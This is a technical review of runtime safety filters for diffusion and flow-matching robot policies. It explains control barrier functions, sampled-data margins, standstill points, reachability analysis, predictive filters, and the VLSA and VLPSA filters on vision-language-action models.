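# Runtime safety filters on diffusion and flow robot policies

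## Robot policies that sample their actions, and the filters that check them

A robot policy is a rule that turns what a robot senses, such as camera images and joint angles, into motor commands. In imitation learning, people steer the robot through a task many times, and a neural network learns to produce similar actions from similar observations. Many recent policies of this kind are generative policies, which draw actions at random from a learned distribution for each observation. They do this using diffusion or flow matching, which are also used to generate images. These policies can fold laundry and assemble boxes, but their training does not guarantee that a given action will keep the arm clear of a person's hand, or even within its own joint limits.

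A runtime safety filter is a separate component between the policy and the motors. It checks each action the policy proposes against a stated constraint, lets the action through if it passes, and otherwise changes or replaces it. It is hard to do this without making the robot fail at its task.

### From noise to an action chunk

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted diffusion from images to robot actions. Training starts from a short sequence of demonstrated actions and adds random noise of a randomly chosen strength. The network sees the noisy sequence, the noise level and the camera images from that moment, and learns to predict the noise that went in. To act, the policy runs this in reverse. It begins with a sequence of pure Gaussian noise and repeats one update:

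A ← α(A − γ ε(O, A, k) + z)

Here A is the current noisy action sequence, O is the observation, k counts the denoising steps, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and z is a small amount of fresh noise. A fixed schedule sets α, γ and the size of z. Each update is effectively a noisy gradient descent step toward action sequences that the demonstrations make likely for that observation. The images only condition the process, so the image encoder runs once per sample, regardless of the number of denoising steps. Chi and colleagues obtained a sample in 0.1 seconds using ten steps on a single consumer graphics card.

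Flow matching gets from noise to actions along a straight line. Take a demonstrated sequence A and a noise sequence z, and mix them in proportion τ, which runs from 0 to 1:

X(τ) = (1 − τ)z + τA

A point travelling along this line has the constant velocity A − z. The network v learns to predict that velocity from X(τ), τ and the observation O. To generate actions, the policy starts from noise and takes a few steps of size δ, X ← X + δ v(X, τ, O), until τ reaches 1.

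*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) attached a flow-matching generator to a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet. The resulting vision-language-action (VLA) model has 3.3 billion parameters. It takes two or three camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint angles, and returns 50 future actions after ten flow steps. By November 2026, *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had built a VLA model on a backbone of 552 billion parameters, with four flow steps per sample. On a real two-armed robot, it succeeded at plugging in a charger in 9 in 10 trials, compared with 4 in 10 with a backbone of 2 billion parameters.

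All these policies produce an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot usually executes part of it before querying the policy again. Chunks give the robot actions to execute while the policy computes the next ones. ScaleVLA needs a median of 216 milliseconds per chunk on four data-centre GPUs, and 384 milliseconds for the round trip on the real robot, while π0 can send commands up to 50 times a second. Chunks also help keep the robot's motion consistent. A policy that sampled a single action at every step could start round an obstacle on the left, then sample an action that belongs to the right-hand route, and jitter between the two. However, a robot that executes a long stretch of actions before the next query responds late to surprises. Chi and colleagues found that executing eight steps per query worked best on most of their tasks, and Yu and colleagues also execute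 eight, out of sixteen predicted, on one of their benchmarks. Some systems compute the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one, as *Rho* (2026), another flow-matching VLA model, can do with a technique called real-time chunking.

While the robot executes a batch of planned actions, the policy runs open-loop, meaning that new camera images don't affect the commands. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) ran a policy on a real arm that executed six actions of 33 milliseconds each per query. A person's hand can move during that fifth of a second, but the planned actions stay the same. A filter meant to prevent collisions with moving people therefore has to run faster than the policy, and theirs can run a thousand times a second.

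### Several ways of doing the same task

Demonstrators can do the same task in different ways. In Push-T, a standard test in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the tool can go round the block to the left or to the right. A mode is a way of doing the task that the policy gives substantial probability. A regression policy learns by squared error to return a single action per observation, so it tends towards the average of the demonstrated actions. In Push-T, averaging the left and right paths would send the tool straight into the block.

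*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) shows this on a planar navigation task with four routes. Regression can average the routes and hit an obstacle, while flow matching recovers all four. Flow matching also trains on squared error, so it averages too, but over velocities. The routes stay separate because each sample starts from random noise, and different draws of noise follow the learned velocities to different routes.

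Researchers disagree about whether trained policies make much use of this ability. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow-matching and regression policies with identical network architectures on 28 benchmarks and found a real performance gap only on a few tasks that demand high precision. Pan and colleagues also drew many samples from the flow policies at states chosen for their ambiguity, including Push-T with the tool on the block's axis of symmetry. The samples formed a single cluster, and on Push-T every one went to the same side. Replacing each sample with the mean of 64 samples should have sharply reduced success if the modes were distinct, but success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of generative policies to computing the action in several supervised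 steps, with noise added during training.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chi and colleagues, whose diffusion policy approached the Push-T block from either side about equally often. *MOSS* (2026), which proposes a way to control modes directly, notes that modes can become entangled or collapse during generation. Jia and colleagues add that most phases of a task have only one sensible course of action, and that variety matters where the task branches. The safest reading is that sampling allows several modes but doesn't guarantee them, so each policy needs checking. This matters for filtering because, if the policy has a second route, a filter that blocks the first can leave the robot in situations the policy has learned to handle. If there is only one route, any large correction takes the robot away from what the policy has learned.

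### What a filter is, and what it can promise

A safety filter is a map u = F(x, a). It takes the state x of the robot and its surroundings and the nominal action a, which the policy proposes, and returns the action u that the robot executes. The filter intervenes when u differs from a. To call such a map a safety filter, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, require that a robot starting from any state in a specified set remain in the safe set of states for all later time. They also define the filter-inactive set, the states in which the nominal action passes unchanged. Between two filters with the same guarantee, the one with the larger filter-inactive set interferes less.

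The hard part is keeping the robot safe "for all later time". An arm moving fast towards a wall two centimetres away may not hit it during the next command, but no command can now stop the arm in time. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control, because an action that breaks no constraint now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. A filter that only checks whether the next position is free of obstacles will therefore sometimes have no safe action left. It needs a stricter condition that ensures forward invariance, which means that a system starting in a chosen set of states never leaves it. A control barrier function, for instance, limits how quickly the robot may approach the edge of that set.

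Constraints differ in how strictly they must be met. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) expresses a constraint as a function c of state, action and disturbance that should stay at or below zero. A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step, while a probabilistic constraint requires it with at least a stated probability. A soft constraint allows c ≤ s for some excess s ≥ 0 and adds a penalty for the excess to the objective that the policy minimises, so the policy will still violate the constraint when the task reward outweighs the penalty. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, as in a collision, and penalties for exploration in simulation or for violations from which the system can recover. It advises using penalties in training and a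 hard filter during deployment.

A formal guarantee is a theorem that the constraint holds whenever certain listed assumptions hold. Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem statement. The filter of Römer and colleagues, for example, assumes bounded errors in measuring where people and objects are, limits on how fast those can move and accelerate, and a bounded error in how closely the arm follows its planned motion. A low measured violation rate is a different kind of evidence. Römer and colleagues saw no violations in 30 trials per task with their filter on, but 30 clean trials alone rule out, at 95% confidence, only a violation rate above roughly one trial in ten. The theorem also covers motions that nobody tested, but it no longer applies if a person moves faster than the assumed limit.

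### Why safe demonstrations are not enough

In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy trained only on demonstrations that respect a constraint will respect it too. They collected 300 successful demonstrations for each of four tasks on a simulated robot with two six-jointed arms. They set each joint's limits to its smallest and largest values in the demonstrations, after checking these against the manufacturer's limits, so all the training data lay within the limits. They then trained two policies on these data without any filter: π0.5, a VLA model, and Fast-WAM, which also learns to predict video during training. They ran each policy for 100 episodes per task in settings like those in the training data. The step safety rate is the share of executed control steps at which all twelve joints stayed within their limits.

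| Task | π0.5: step safety | π0.5: task success | Fast-WAM: step safety | Fast-WAM: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift pot | 83.6% | 100% | 15.1% | 100% |
| Place shoe | 20.4% | 90% | 5.9% | 93% |
| Hang mug | 64.6% | 21% | 39.7% | 42% |
| Place empty cup | 37.0% | 90% | 31.3% | 98% |

Averaged over the tasks, π0.5 stayed within the limits on 51% of steps and Fast-WAM on 23%. Adding a limit on how far a joint may move in one step, also taken from the demonstrations, lowered these averages to 48% and 20%. Ma and colleagues attribute the violations to errors in fitting the data, errors in the sampling steps, and drift away from the training distribution. The violations can't be detected from task success, since Fast-WAM placed the shoe in 93 of 100 episodes while breaking a limit on 94% of its steps.

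The limits mark the edge of the data, which need not be the edge of anything harmful, and a step fails if even one of the twelve joints crosses its limit, so these numbers do not mean that the robots were dangerous most of the time. In the pot task, five of the twelve lower limits are zero to three decimal places, so a joint that rests at zero breaks its limit when the policy's output falls slightly below. Ma and colleagues report how often the policies crossed the limits, but not by how much. The test does show that training a policy only on data inside a boundary does not ensure that its outputs stay inside.

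Demonstrations cannot cover every situation that matters when people move near the robot. Römer and colleagues ran unfiltered policies on a real arm for three tasks: sorting blocks next to a person, taking objects from a person's hand, and feeding. The policies finished 79% of trials on average, but they violated the safety constraint on 56% of time steps and at least once in every trial. Their safe success rate, the share of trials completed without a violation, was therefore zero. The constraint was cautious because it counted contact that could occur given bounds on the person's movement, whether or not the robot touched anyone.

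### The cost of an intervention, and where a constraint can enter

The main difficulty is that an intervention can keep the robot safe and still put it in a state the policy cannot handle. The policy learned from demonstrations recorded without a filter. If a filter pushes the arm aside, the next camera image may show an out-of-distribution state, one unlike anything in those demonstrations, and the actions the policy then samples are unreliable. Scale has not removed this weakness. ScaleVLA succeeds on 96% of the tasks in a standard simulated benchmark, but on 45% when the test alters the objects or the surroundings. In the sorting task of Römer and colleagues, a barrier filter that steered the arm away from the person often left it in positions from which the policy did not recover, and the robot completed 43% of trials. With a filter that only slowed or stopped the arm along its planned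 path, it completed 80%.

Designers have tried to ease this conflict by changing when the constraint is applied. The simplest choice is to apply it after sampling. The policy completes its chunk of actions, and the filter replaces any unsafe action, typically with the nearest safe one. This works with an existing, unmodified policy, but the policy was not trained with the corrections. The constraint can also be applied during sampling, to the partly formed chunk at each denoising or flow step, so that the remaining steps can adjust the other actions to the correction. Römer and colleagues point out that steering the sample with a cost function gives no hard guarantee, and that stronger corrections at every step take a lot of computation. A third option, redrawing, discards unsafe samples and draws new ones, so the robot executes only actions the policy produced. It works only if the policy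 can produce a safe sample, and a policy whose samples all cluster on one route may not produce one.

A filter that stops the robot keeps the planned path and changes only the speed. It always has a failsafe plan ready, which is a verified motion to a safe halt. Stopping works well when a person is in the way and will move on. It is less suited to obstacles that stay on the path, and Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work. The constraint can also be applied during training. Training with penalties makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out at any given step. Ma and colleagues instead apply the same hard limit in training and in use, so the policy learns with the corrections already in place.

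## How a filter computes the nearest safe action

A filter that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one needs a rule for which actions are safe in the current state. Control barrier functions (CBFs) supply such a rule, and engineers have used them on cars, drones and walking robots. The method starts from a model of how the robot responds to commands. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give an overview of the theory for models of the form

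ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change, f(x) is how the state would change with no command, and g(x)u is the effect of the command u. The model is control-affine, so doubling the command doubles its effect. For a robot that instantly reaches any commanded velocity, f is zero and the model reduces to ẋ = u.

### The barrier condition

The designer describes the safe set with a function h of the state that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a gripper near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system never leaves such a set if and only if h is not decreasing at any point on the edge. This condition restricts the robot only once it reaches the edge, so a filter cannot use it to adjust the robot's motion beforehand. Some later methods required h not to decrease anywhere in the set, which would prevent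 a gripper from ever moving closer to the wall.

The CBF condition lets h decrease, but more slowly the closer it is to zero:

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γ h(x)

The left side is the rate of change of h under the command u, and the gain γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. More generally, any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace γh. The function h is a CBF if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the inequality.

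The inequality implies forward invariance. If it holds at all times, e^(γt)h never decreases, because its rate of change, e^(γt)(ḣ + γh), is at least zero. So h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), and a robot that starts with h above zero keeps it above zero. If an error pushes the robot slightly outside the set, −γh becomes positive, and the inequality forces h to rise. Ames and colleagues also state a converse for bounded safe sets with well-behaved edges. If any controller can keep the robot inside such a set, then h satisfies the CBF condition for some choice of that increasing function.

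The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. Given the nominal action a, it finds

the u that minimises ½‖u − a‖², subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −γ h(x)

This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u. With one constraint and no limits on u, it has an explicit solution. The margin by which the nominal action a satisfies the condition is s = ∇h·(f + ga) + γh. If s is zero or more, the filter returns a unchanged. If s is negative, it returns a + (|s|/‖b‖²)b, where b = gᵀ∇h is the direction in command space that raises h fastest. This correction is just large enough to satisfy the condition, and it leaves the part of a perpendicular to b unchanged.

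Suppose a gripper is 0.10 m from a wall, the gain is 2 per second, and the policy commands 0.5 m/s towards the wall. The distance shrinks at the speed of approach, so the condition limits that speed to 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 m/s, and the filter returns 0.2 m/s. If the policy also commands 0.3 m/s along the wall, that component passes unchanged. The limit falls as the gripper gets closer. If the policy keeps commanding 0.5 m/s towards the wall, the gripper is 1.4 cm away after one second and 1.8 mm away after two, and it never reaches the wall. With a gain of 5, the original command would have passed unchanged, since 5 × 0.10 = 0.5. A higher gain therefore makes the filter intervene less often and brake later.

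### Why random actions do not weaken the proof

The proof depends only on the command that reaches the motors, not on where the nominal action came from or how likely it was. If a generative policy samples an absurd action once in a million queries, the filter corrects it like any other, so nobody has to estimate how often this happens. Randomness in the policy affects how often the filter intervenes and by how much, but not whether the constraint holds.

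Ames and colleagues state the theorem for Lipschitz continuous controllers, which give nearby commands in nearby states. A policy that samples its actions does not have this property, since two queries in the same state can give quite different actions. Usevitch, Garg and Panagou (2020) removed the continuity requirement in *Strong Invariance Using Control Barrier Functions*. They proved invariance for commands that may jump arbitrarily over time, including under actuator limits, provided the safe set is bounded and h is a strict CBF. A CBF is strict if, at every point on the edge of the safe set, some available command moves the robot inwards rather than merely along the edge.

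### What goes wrong between control steps

The proof also assumes that the filter checks the condition continuously. A real controller computes a command and holds it for a fixed time step before computing the next. Suppose the same gripper is 0.10 m from the wall, with a gain of 12 per second and a step of 0.1 s. The permitted speed is 12 × 0.10 = 1.2 m/s. If the policy outputs that speed or more, the gripper would travel 0.12 m before the next check, so it hits the wall. The command satisfied the condition when the filter checked it, but halfway through the step the gripper is 0.04 m from the wall, where the limit is 0.48 m/s, and it is still moving at 1.2 m/s.

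A gripper that moves at the permitted speed γd for a step of length T ends at distance (1 − γT)d, so it stays clear of the wall only if γT is at most 1. Filters designed for sampled time therefore require h at the next step to be at least (1 − c) times its current value, for some c between 0 and 1. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, proved a version that also covers the time between samples. It caps the gain at 1/T, which is 10 per second for a step of 0.1 s, and subtracts a margin of ½Tη from the permitted rate of approach. The number η bounds how quickly the rate of change of h can change during the step. It is zero for a gripper moving at constant speed towards a flat wall, but usually not near a curved obstacle.

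If such margins are too wide, they can keep the robot from completing its task. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot going around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units, using a time step of 0.1 s. A margin based on worst-case rates of change ruled out a strip at least 0.54 units wide along the edge of the safe set, while their own margin ruled out only 0.013 units. Making the time step ten times shorter shrinks their margin a hundredfold and the worst-case margin tenfold. When they added a second obstacle that left a corridor 0.3 units wide, their filter let the robot through and the others made it stop. Another approach is to accept a small overshoot. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding a command is small enough, the robot stays inside a slightly enlarged set, so a designer can make the original set small enough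 that the enlarged one is still safe.

The relevant step is the time between the filter's checks. For the real-arm policy described earlier, a filter that checked only once per query would have a step of 0.2 s, which would limit its gain to 5 per second. A filter that checks every command can use a higher gain and intervene less.

### Safe, and at a standstill

A filter can keep a robot from finishing its task when a round obstacle lies exactly between the robot and its goal. In this example, the robot follows velocity commands, the policy always outputs 0.5 m/s straight towards the goal, and the gain is again 2. The filter starts to slow the robot 0.25 m from the obstacle's surface. It permits 0.2 m/s at 0.10 m and only 0.02 m/s at 0.01 m, so the robot always satisfies the constraint but creeps towards the surface without ever reaching it or the goal.

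The filter stops the robot at the obstacle's surface, even though a route round the obstacle exists and moving sideways would satisfy the condition. The quadratic program minimises the change to the current command, regardless of whether the robot makes progress. Stopping changes the requested velocity by 0.5 m/s, whereas sliding sideways at 0.5 m/s would change it by 0.71 m/s.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves where a safety filter can bring a robot to a standstill at an obstacle. If the robot follows velocity commands, these are the points on the obstacle's surface where the unfiltered motion points straight into the obstacle. They do not depend on the choice of gain or barrier function, so tuning the filter does not remove them. If the robot moves in a plane around a bounded obstacle, the filter is suitably tuned, and the standstill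 points are isolated, their number is odd, so there is at least one.

How much the standstill matters depends on whether it is stable. With the single round obstacle it is unstable, so a robot that starts slightly to one side will slide round, though slowly at first. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a linear controller facing a round obstacle can do no better than one unstable standstill. In its experiment, the initial controller had a stable standstill that trapped robots from a whole region of starting positions. Training the controller together with the filter removed the trap, and every simulated robot then reached the goal. Mestres and colleagues also give an example of a non-convex obstacle where a stable standstill remains under any stabilising controller. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) describes how a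 robot can also circle endlessly near obstacles with hollows.

A small disturbance is sometimes enough to free the robot. In *Realtime Safety Control for Bipedal Robots to Avoid Multiple Obstacles* (2023), a walking robot stopped at the edge of an obstacle that stood directly between it and its target. Adding a small constant turn to its command got it moving again. Random sampling could have the same effect if some of the policy's samples head left or right, but not if they all head straight ahead. The theorems on standstills assume a fixed, smooth controller that would reach the goal from anywhere without the filter. A generative policy doesn't meet those assumptions, so the theorems help explain how a filtered policy can get stuck but can't be used to predict how often it will.

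The smallest correction now may lead to larger corrections later, and the standstill is an extreme case of this weakness. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, trained a network to estimate the total future correction from each state. Their filter uses this estimate to intervene early when that should reduce later corrections. The barrier condition stays a hard constraint, so an inaccurate network can make the filter inefficient but not unsafe. In simulated drone flights past two spherical obstacles, the filter roughly halved the average total correction over 100 starting states. However, the network learns the future corrections for one fixed controller whose command depends only on the state, unlike a policy that samples actions from camera images.

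### Acceleration, motor limits and programs with no solution

So far we have assumed that the robot reaches any commanded speed instantly. Real motors produce forces, which change speed only gradually. If the command is an acceleration, distance to the wall no longer works as a barrier function, because its rate of change is minus the current speed, which the command cannot change immediately. The vector b in the explicit solution is then zero, so the filter has no direction in which to adjust the command. Such a constraint has relative degree two, meaning that the command first appears in the second derivative of h. Most position constraints on robots are of this kind.

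Ames and colleagues describe a remedy that applies the barrier idea twice. They define a second function, ν = ḣ + p₁h, and require ν̇ ≥ −p₂ν for positive numbers p₁ and p₂. If ν and h both start above zero, this condition keeps ν above zero, which keeps h above zero. For the gripper with both numbers set to 2 per second, the maximum permitted acceleration towards the wall is 4d − 4v, where d is the distance and v the speed of approach. At 0.10 m and 0.15 m/s this is −0.2 m/s², so the filter makes the gripper brake even though its speed is below the earlier limit of 0.2 m/s. Sampled time causes the same problem here as before, and *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) extends the correction for it to constraints of this type.

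That remedy still needs motors that can brake hard enough. Suppose the gripper can brake at no more than 1 m/s². From 0.5 m/s it needs 0.125 m to stop, so at 0.10 m from the wall a collision is already certain. A valid barrier function must therefore reach zero where failure becomes unavoidable. One way to build it is to choose a backup manoeuvre and define h as the smallest distance to the wall the robot would reach if it began that manoeuvre now. With full braking, this gives h = d − v²/2 for the gripper. The backup manoeuvre then always satisfies the CBF condition within the safe set, so the filter always has a permitted action. A poor choice of manoeuvre makes the safe set smaller than it needs to be.

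For more complicated robots, nobody can write this function down. In *Safety on the Fly*, Knoedler, So and colleagues (2025) instead compute it during operation by simulating the backup manoeuvre a few moments ahead. The result is a valid barrier function if the worst point of the manoeuvre always falls within the simulated time. They used the method on a real quadcopter, treating model errors as bounded disturbances.

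If the designer ignores motor limits, the quadratic program can become infeasible, meaning that no available command satisfies the condition. This can also happen when constraints conflict, for instance if a person approaches the arm from one side and a wall is on the other. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that a permitted command exists. A common repair is to soften one of the conditions with a slack variable. Ames and colleagues relax the requirement to make progress, and Autenrieb and colleagues relax the requirement to save future effort. Both keep the barrier as a hard constraint. Adding slack to the barrier would ensure that the filter always finds an answer, but the safety guarantee would no longer hold.

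### Computing where failure becomes unavoidable

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds the largest possible safe set instead of relying on a designer's guess at a barrier function or backup manoeuvre. The procedure in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) starts with a function l(x), the signed distance from state x to the nearest failure, such as a collision. The value function V(x) is the smallest distance that will occur from x onwards if the controller acts optimally to avoid failure under worst-case disturbances, such as wind. A solver computes V on a grid of states by working backwards in time from the failures until the values stop changing. Where V is zero or below, the worst disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. For the braking gripper with no disturbance, full braking is the best response, so V equals the earlier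 function d − v²/2.

The filter used with this value function is least-restrictive switching, which passes every nominal action unchanged while V is positive. When V reaches zero, the filter replaces the policy's action with the fallback command that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance, and it returns control to the policy once V is positive again. The policy is unrestricted until the switch, but the intervention can be abrupt. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023), the filter avoided the obstacles, but its commands jumped back and forth between the motors' limits. A gentler option is to use a value function of this kind as the barrier function in the quadratic program, so that the filter limits the approach to the edge of the safe set well before V reaches zero. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control*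 (2021) developed the theory for this.

Switching at the last moment can also fail because the filter checks the state only at intervals. Borquez simulated a small car driving at 0.3 m/s among four round obstacles, with exact knowledge of its state and dynamics. With control steps of 0.1 s, only 11 of 100 runs were free of collisions, because the car could cross the edge of the safe set between two checks. Borquez then enlarged the region that triggers the fallback to include every state from which the car could cross the edge within one step. This raised the number of collision-free runs from 11 to 67 with steps of 0.1 s, and from 6 to 86 with steps of 0.4 s. The car now switched before crossing the edge, but some runs still ended in collisions. The value function is computed as if the fallback controller could adjust its command continuously, but the fallback also runs in steps. Longer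 steps gave a larger trigger region, which probably compensated for some of this error.

The main drawback is the computation required before deployment, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The car's three variables needed a grid of about five million points. A six-joint arm has twelve variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so a grid with 100 values per variable would have 10²⁴ points. Knoedler and colleagues say grid solvers are practical only below five dimensions. Neural networks can approximate V in higher dimensions. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) did this for a racing car with eight state variables, and the filter ran in about 3 milliseconds. A learned V has no safety guarantee until someone verifies the network, and the same is true of value functions learned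 from camera images.

### Planning a way out at every step

A predictive safety filter does not compute the safe set in advance. Before it accepts an action, it looks for a complete plan that starts with that action and ends somewhere known to be safe. In the basic version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the filter chooses a sequence of N commands, u(0) to u(N−1), to

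minimise ‖u(0) − a‖, subject to x(i+1) = M(x(i), u(i)), every state and command within its limits, and x(N) in the terminal safe set

M is a model that predicts the next state, and x(0) is the current state. The terminal safe set contains states where a simple known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. For an arm, it could be all collision-free positions at rest. Only the first command has to be close to the nominal action. The rest of the plan proves that the robot can still reach the terminal safe set. The robot executes the first command, and the filter plans again at the next step.

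The gripper, with its braking limit of 1 m/s², is now 0.10 m from the wall and moving toward it at 0.3 m/s, so it needs 0.045 m to stop. The policy outputs a command to continue at the same speed. After one step of 0.1 s the gripper would be 0.07 m away and could still stop, so the predictive filter accepts the action. A second such step would leave it 0.04 m away, too close to stop in time, so the filter slows it down. A barrier filter with a gain of 2 would have intervened at 0.15 m. The predictive filter can wait longer because it calculates the braking distance explicitly.

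If the filter found a plan at the last step but cannot find a full-length one now, the remaining N − 1 commands of the old plan still lead to the terminal set. The filter therefore solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter, and keeps shortening it until it finds a new full-length plan or the robot reaches the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. With an exact model, the robot is safe at all times if a plan exists at the start. For a model with errors, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the limits progressively along the plan. The robot then stays safe with a chosen probability, as long as the errors stay within a sufficiently small bound with that probability. In simulation, a learning algorithm with this filter had to swing up a pendulum without overshooting the top by more than 5 degrees. It succeeded after eight attempts with no violation, while the same algorithm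 without the filter broke the limits.

This flexibility requires more online computation. The barrier filter solves one small quadratic program per step, whereas the predictive filter solves a problem that is usually non-convex, and Knoedler and colleagues note that the computing time typically grows with the cube of the horizon. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out that even minor deviations from the modelling assumptions can make the predictive filter fail. They add a second planning problem with softened constraints. This problem always has a solution and steers the robot back to states where the original filter works, though the robot may violate the constraint until it gets there.

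## Barrier filters on vision-language-action models, and the collisions that remain

The filters described so far use known geometry, such as the distance to a wall or the radius of an obstacle. A VLA model works from camera images and has no list of obstacles, so a designer who adds a barrier filter has to build the geometry from sensor data. The designer also has to decide which objects the robot may touch, because a filter that kept the gripper away from every object would prevent it from picking anything up.

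### VLSA: one obstacle, one ellipsoid

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a barrier filter to π0.5 without retraining the model. They call the design VLSA and their implementation AEGIS, and later papers use both names for the same filter.

The filter first uses a vision-language model to identify the object most likely to get in the robot's way. Given the instruction and a camera image, the model outputs a short name such as "red milk carton". An object detector draws a box around that object in the image, and the software uses depth readings from two cameras to convert the pixels in the box into points in space. To remove stray readings, it discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster. It then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses that cluster. A second ellipsoid of fixed size encloses the end effector, the gripper assembly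 at the end of the arm.

The barrier function h is the distance from a plane touching the end effector's ellipsoid to the obstacle's ellipsoid, and it is positive when the plane separates the two. As the arm moves, the filter can move the plane around the end effector so that it keeps separating the two ellipsoids well. A CBF quadratic program then finds the nearest safe velocity in about 0.36 milliseconds, roughly 1/47 of the time the policy needs.

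Hu and colleagues prove that the end effector never touches the obstacle, provided the filter has identified the right object, both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent, and the robot starts clear of the obstacle. The theorem covers one obstacle and one part of the robot. The obstacle's ellipsoid may not enclose the whole object, because the software discards a fifth of the points before fitting it. Hu and colleagues list this among the causes of the collisions they recorded, along with misidentified obstacles, errors in locating them, and contact by parts of the arm that the filter does not cover.

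SafeLIBERO, the benchmark built for these tests, adds household objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. The tasks come from four suites. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the object to pick up, Goal varies the instruction, and Long chains several steps together. Each task has one version with the obstacle beside the target and one with the obstacle across the arm's path. A full test runs 50 episodes of each version, or 1,600 in total.

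With the gripper free to move and turn, π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes and completed the task in 57.8%. With the filter, these figures rose to 68.9% and 67.5%. In a second test, where the gripper could move but not turn, π0.5 with the filter avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes and completed the task in 68.1%. These are the headline figures on the *VLSA* project page.

The filter raised task success because collisions often ruin the task, for example when the arm knocks over an obstacle that then hides the target. In 50 episodes of picking up a milk carton with an obstacle beside it, π0.5 alone collided every time and never completed the task. With the filter, it avoided the obstacle in 78% of episodes and completed the task in 74%. But in the Long suite, with the gripper free to turn, the filter lowered task success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that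 the filter could lift the arm to heights rare in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically and did not recover.

### VLPSA: a barrier for the whole arm

VLSA protects only the objects it names as obstacles. The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) instead treats everything in its map as an obstacle, except the objects that the task requires the robot to touch. It also covers the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding.

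The map is a grid of small cubes, each marked free or occupied according to depth sensors. The software removes the arm's own readings, since otherwise the robot would try to avoid itself. On the real robot, a detector also finds the object to pick up and the place to put it, and the software clears both from the map. The filter then computes a barrier function by solving Poisson's equation in the free space:

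∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with h = 0 on every obstacle surface

The designer chooses a function f that is negative everywhere. The same equation describes the steady temperature of a room with a heat source at every point and surfaces held at zero degrees. The temperature is positive throughout the open space and falls smoothly to zero at each surface, as a barrier function should. In one dimension, between two walls a distance L apart with f = −2, the solution is h = x(L − x). The distance to the nearest wall is also zero at both walls, but it has a kink halfway between them, where the slope that the barrier condition needs is undefined. One solution of Poisson's equation covers any number of obstacles of any shape.

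A filter can check only a finite number of points on the arm. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) proved that checking these points is enough if the map has a buffer. The designer places sample points so that every point on the arm's surface is within a distance ε of one of them, and thickens every obstacle by ε before solving for h. If any part of the arm touched a real obstacle, the nearest sample point would lie inside the thickened one. Keeping all the sample points outside the thickened obstacles therefore keeps the whole surface clear, but the arm needs an extra ε of room on each side to get through a gap.

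VLPSA treats the policy's action chunk as a path for the gripper, joining the actions with straight lines. Filtering each action on its own risks letting the corrections accumulate until the robot has drifted away from what the policy planned. With a path to track, the arm can go around an obstacle and then return. At each control step the filter finds the joint velocities v that

minimise ‖v − a‖² + pδ², subject to ∇h(yᵢ)·Jᵢv + ∂h/∂t ≥ −αh(yᵢ) for every sample point yᵢ, and V̇ ≤ −γV + δ

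Here a is the nominal joint velocity, and Jᵢ converts joint velocities into the velocity of point yᵢ. The term ∂h/∂t accounts for moving obstacles. V measures how far the gripper is from its planned position and orientation, and the last condition requires this error to shrink. The slack δ lets the robot fall behind or leave the path, with a penalty set by p, but the barrier conditions have no slack.

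When the gripper closes on an object, VLPSA encloses the object in a bounding volume, places sample points on its surface and treats it as part of the last link. The proof then covers the object too, as long as it does not shift in the gripper.

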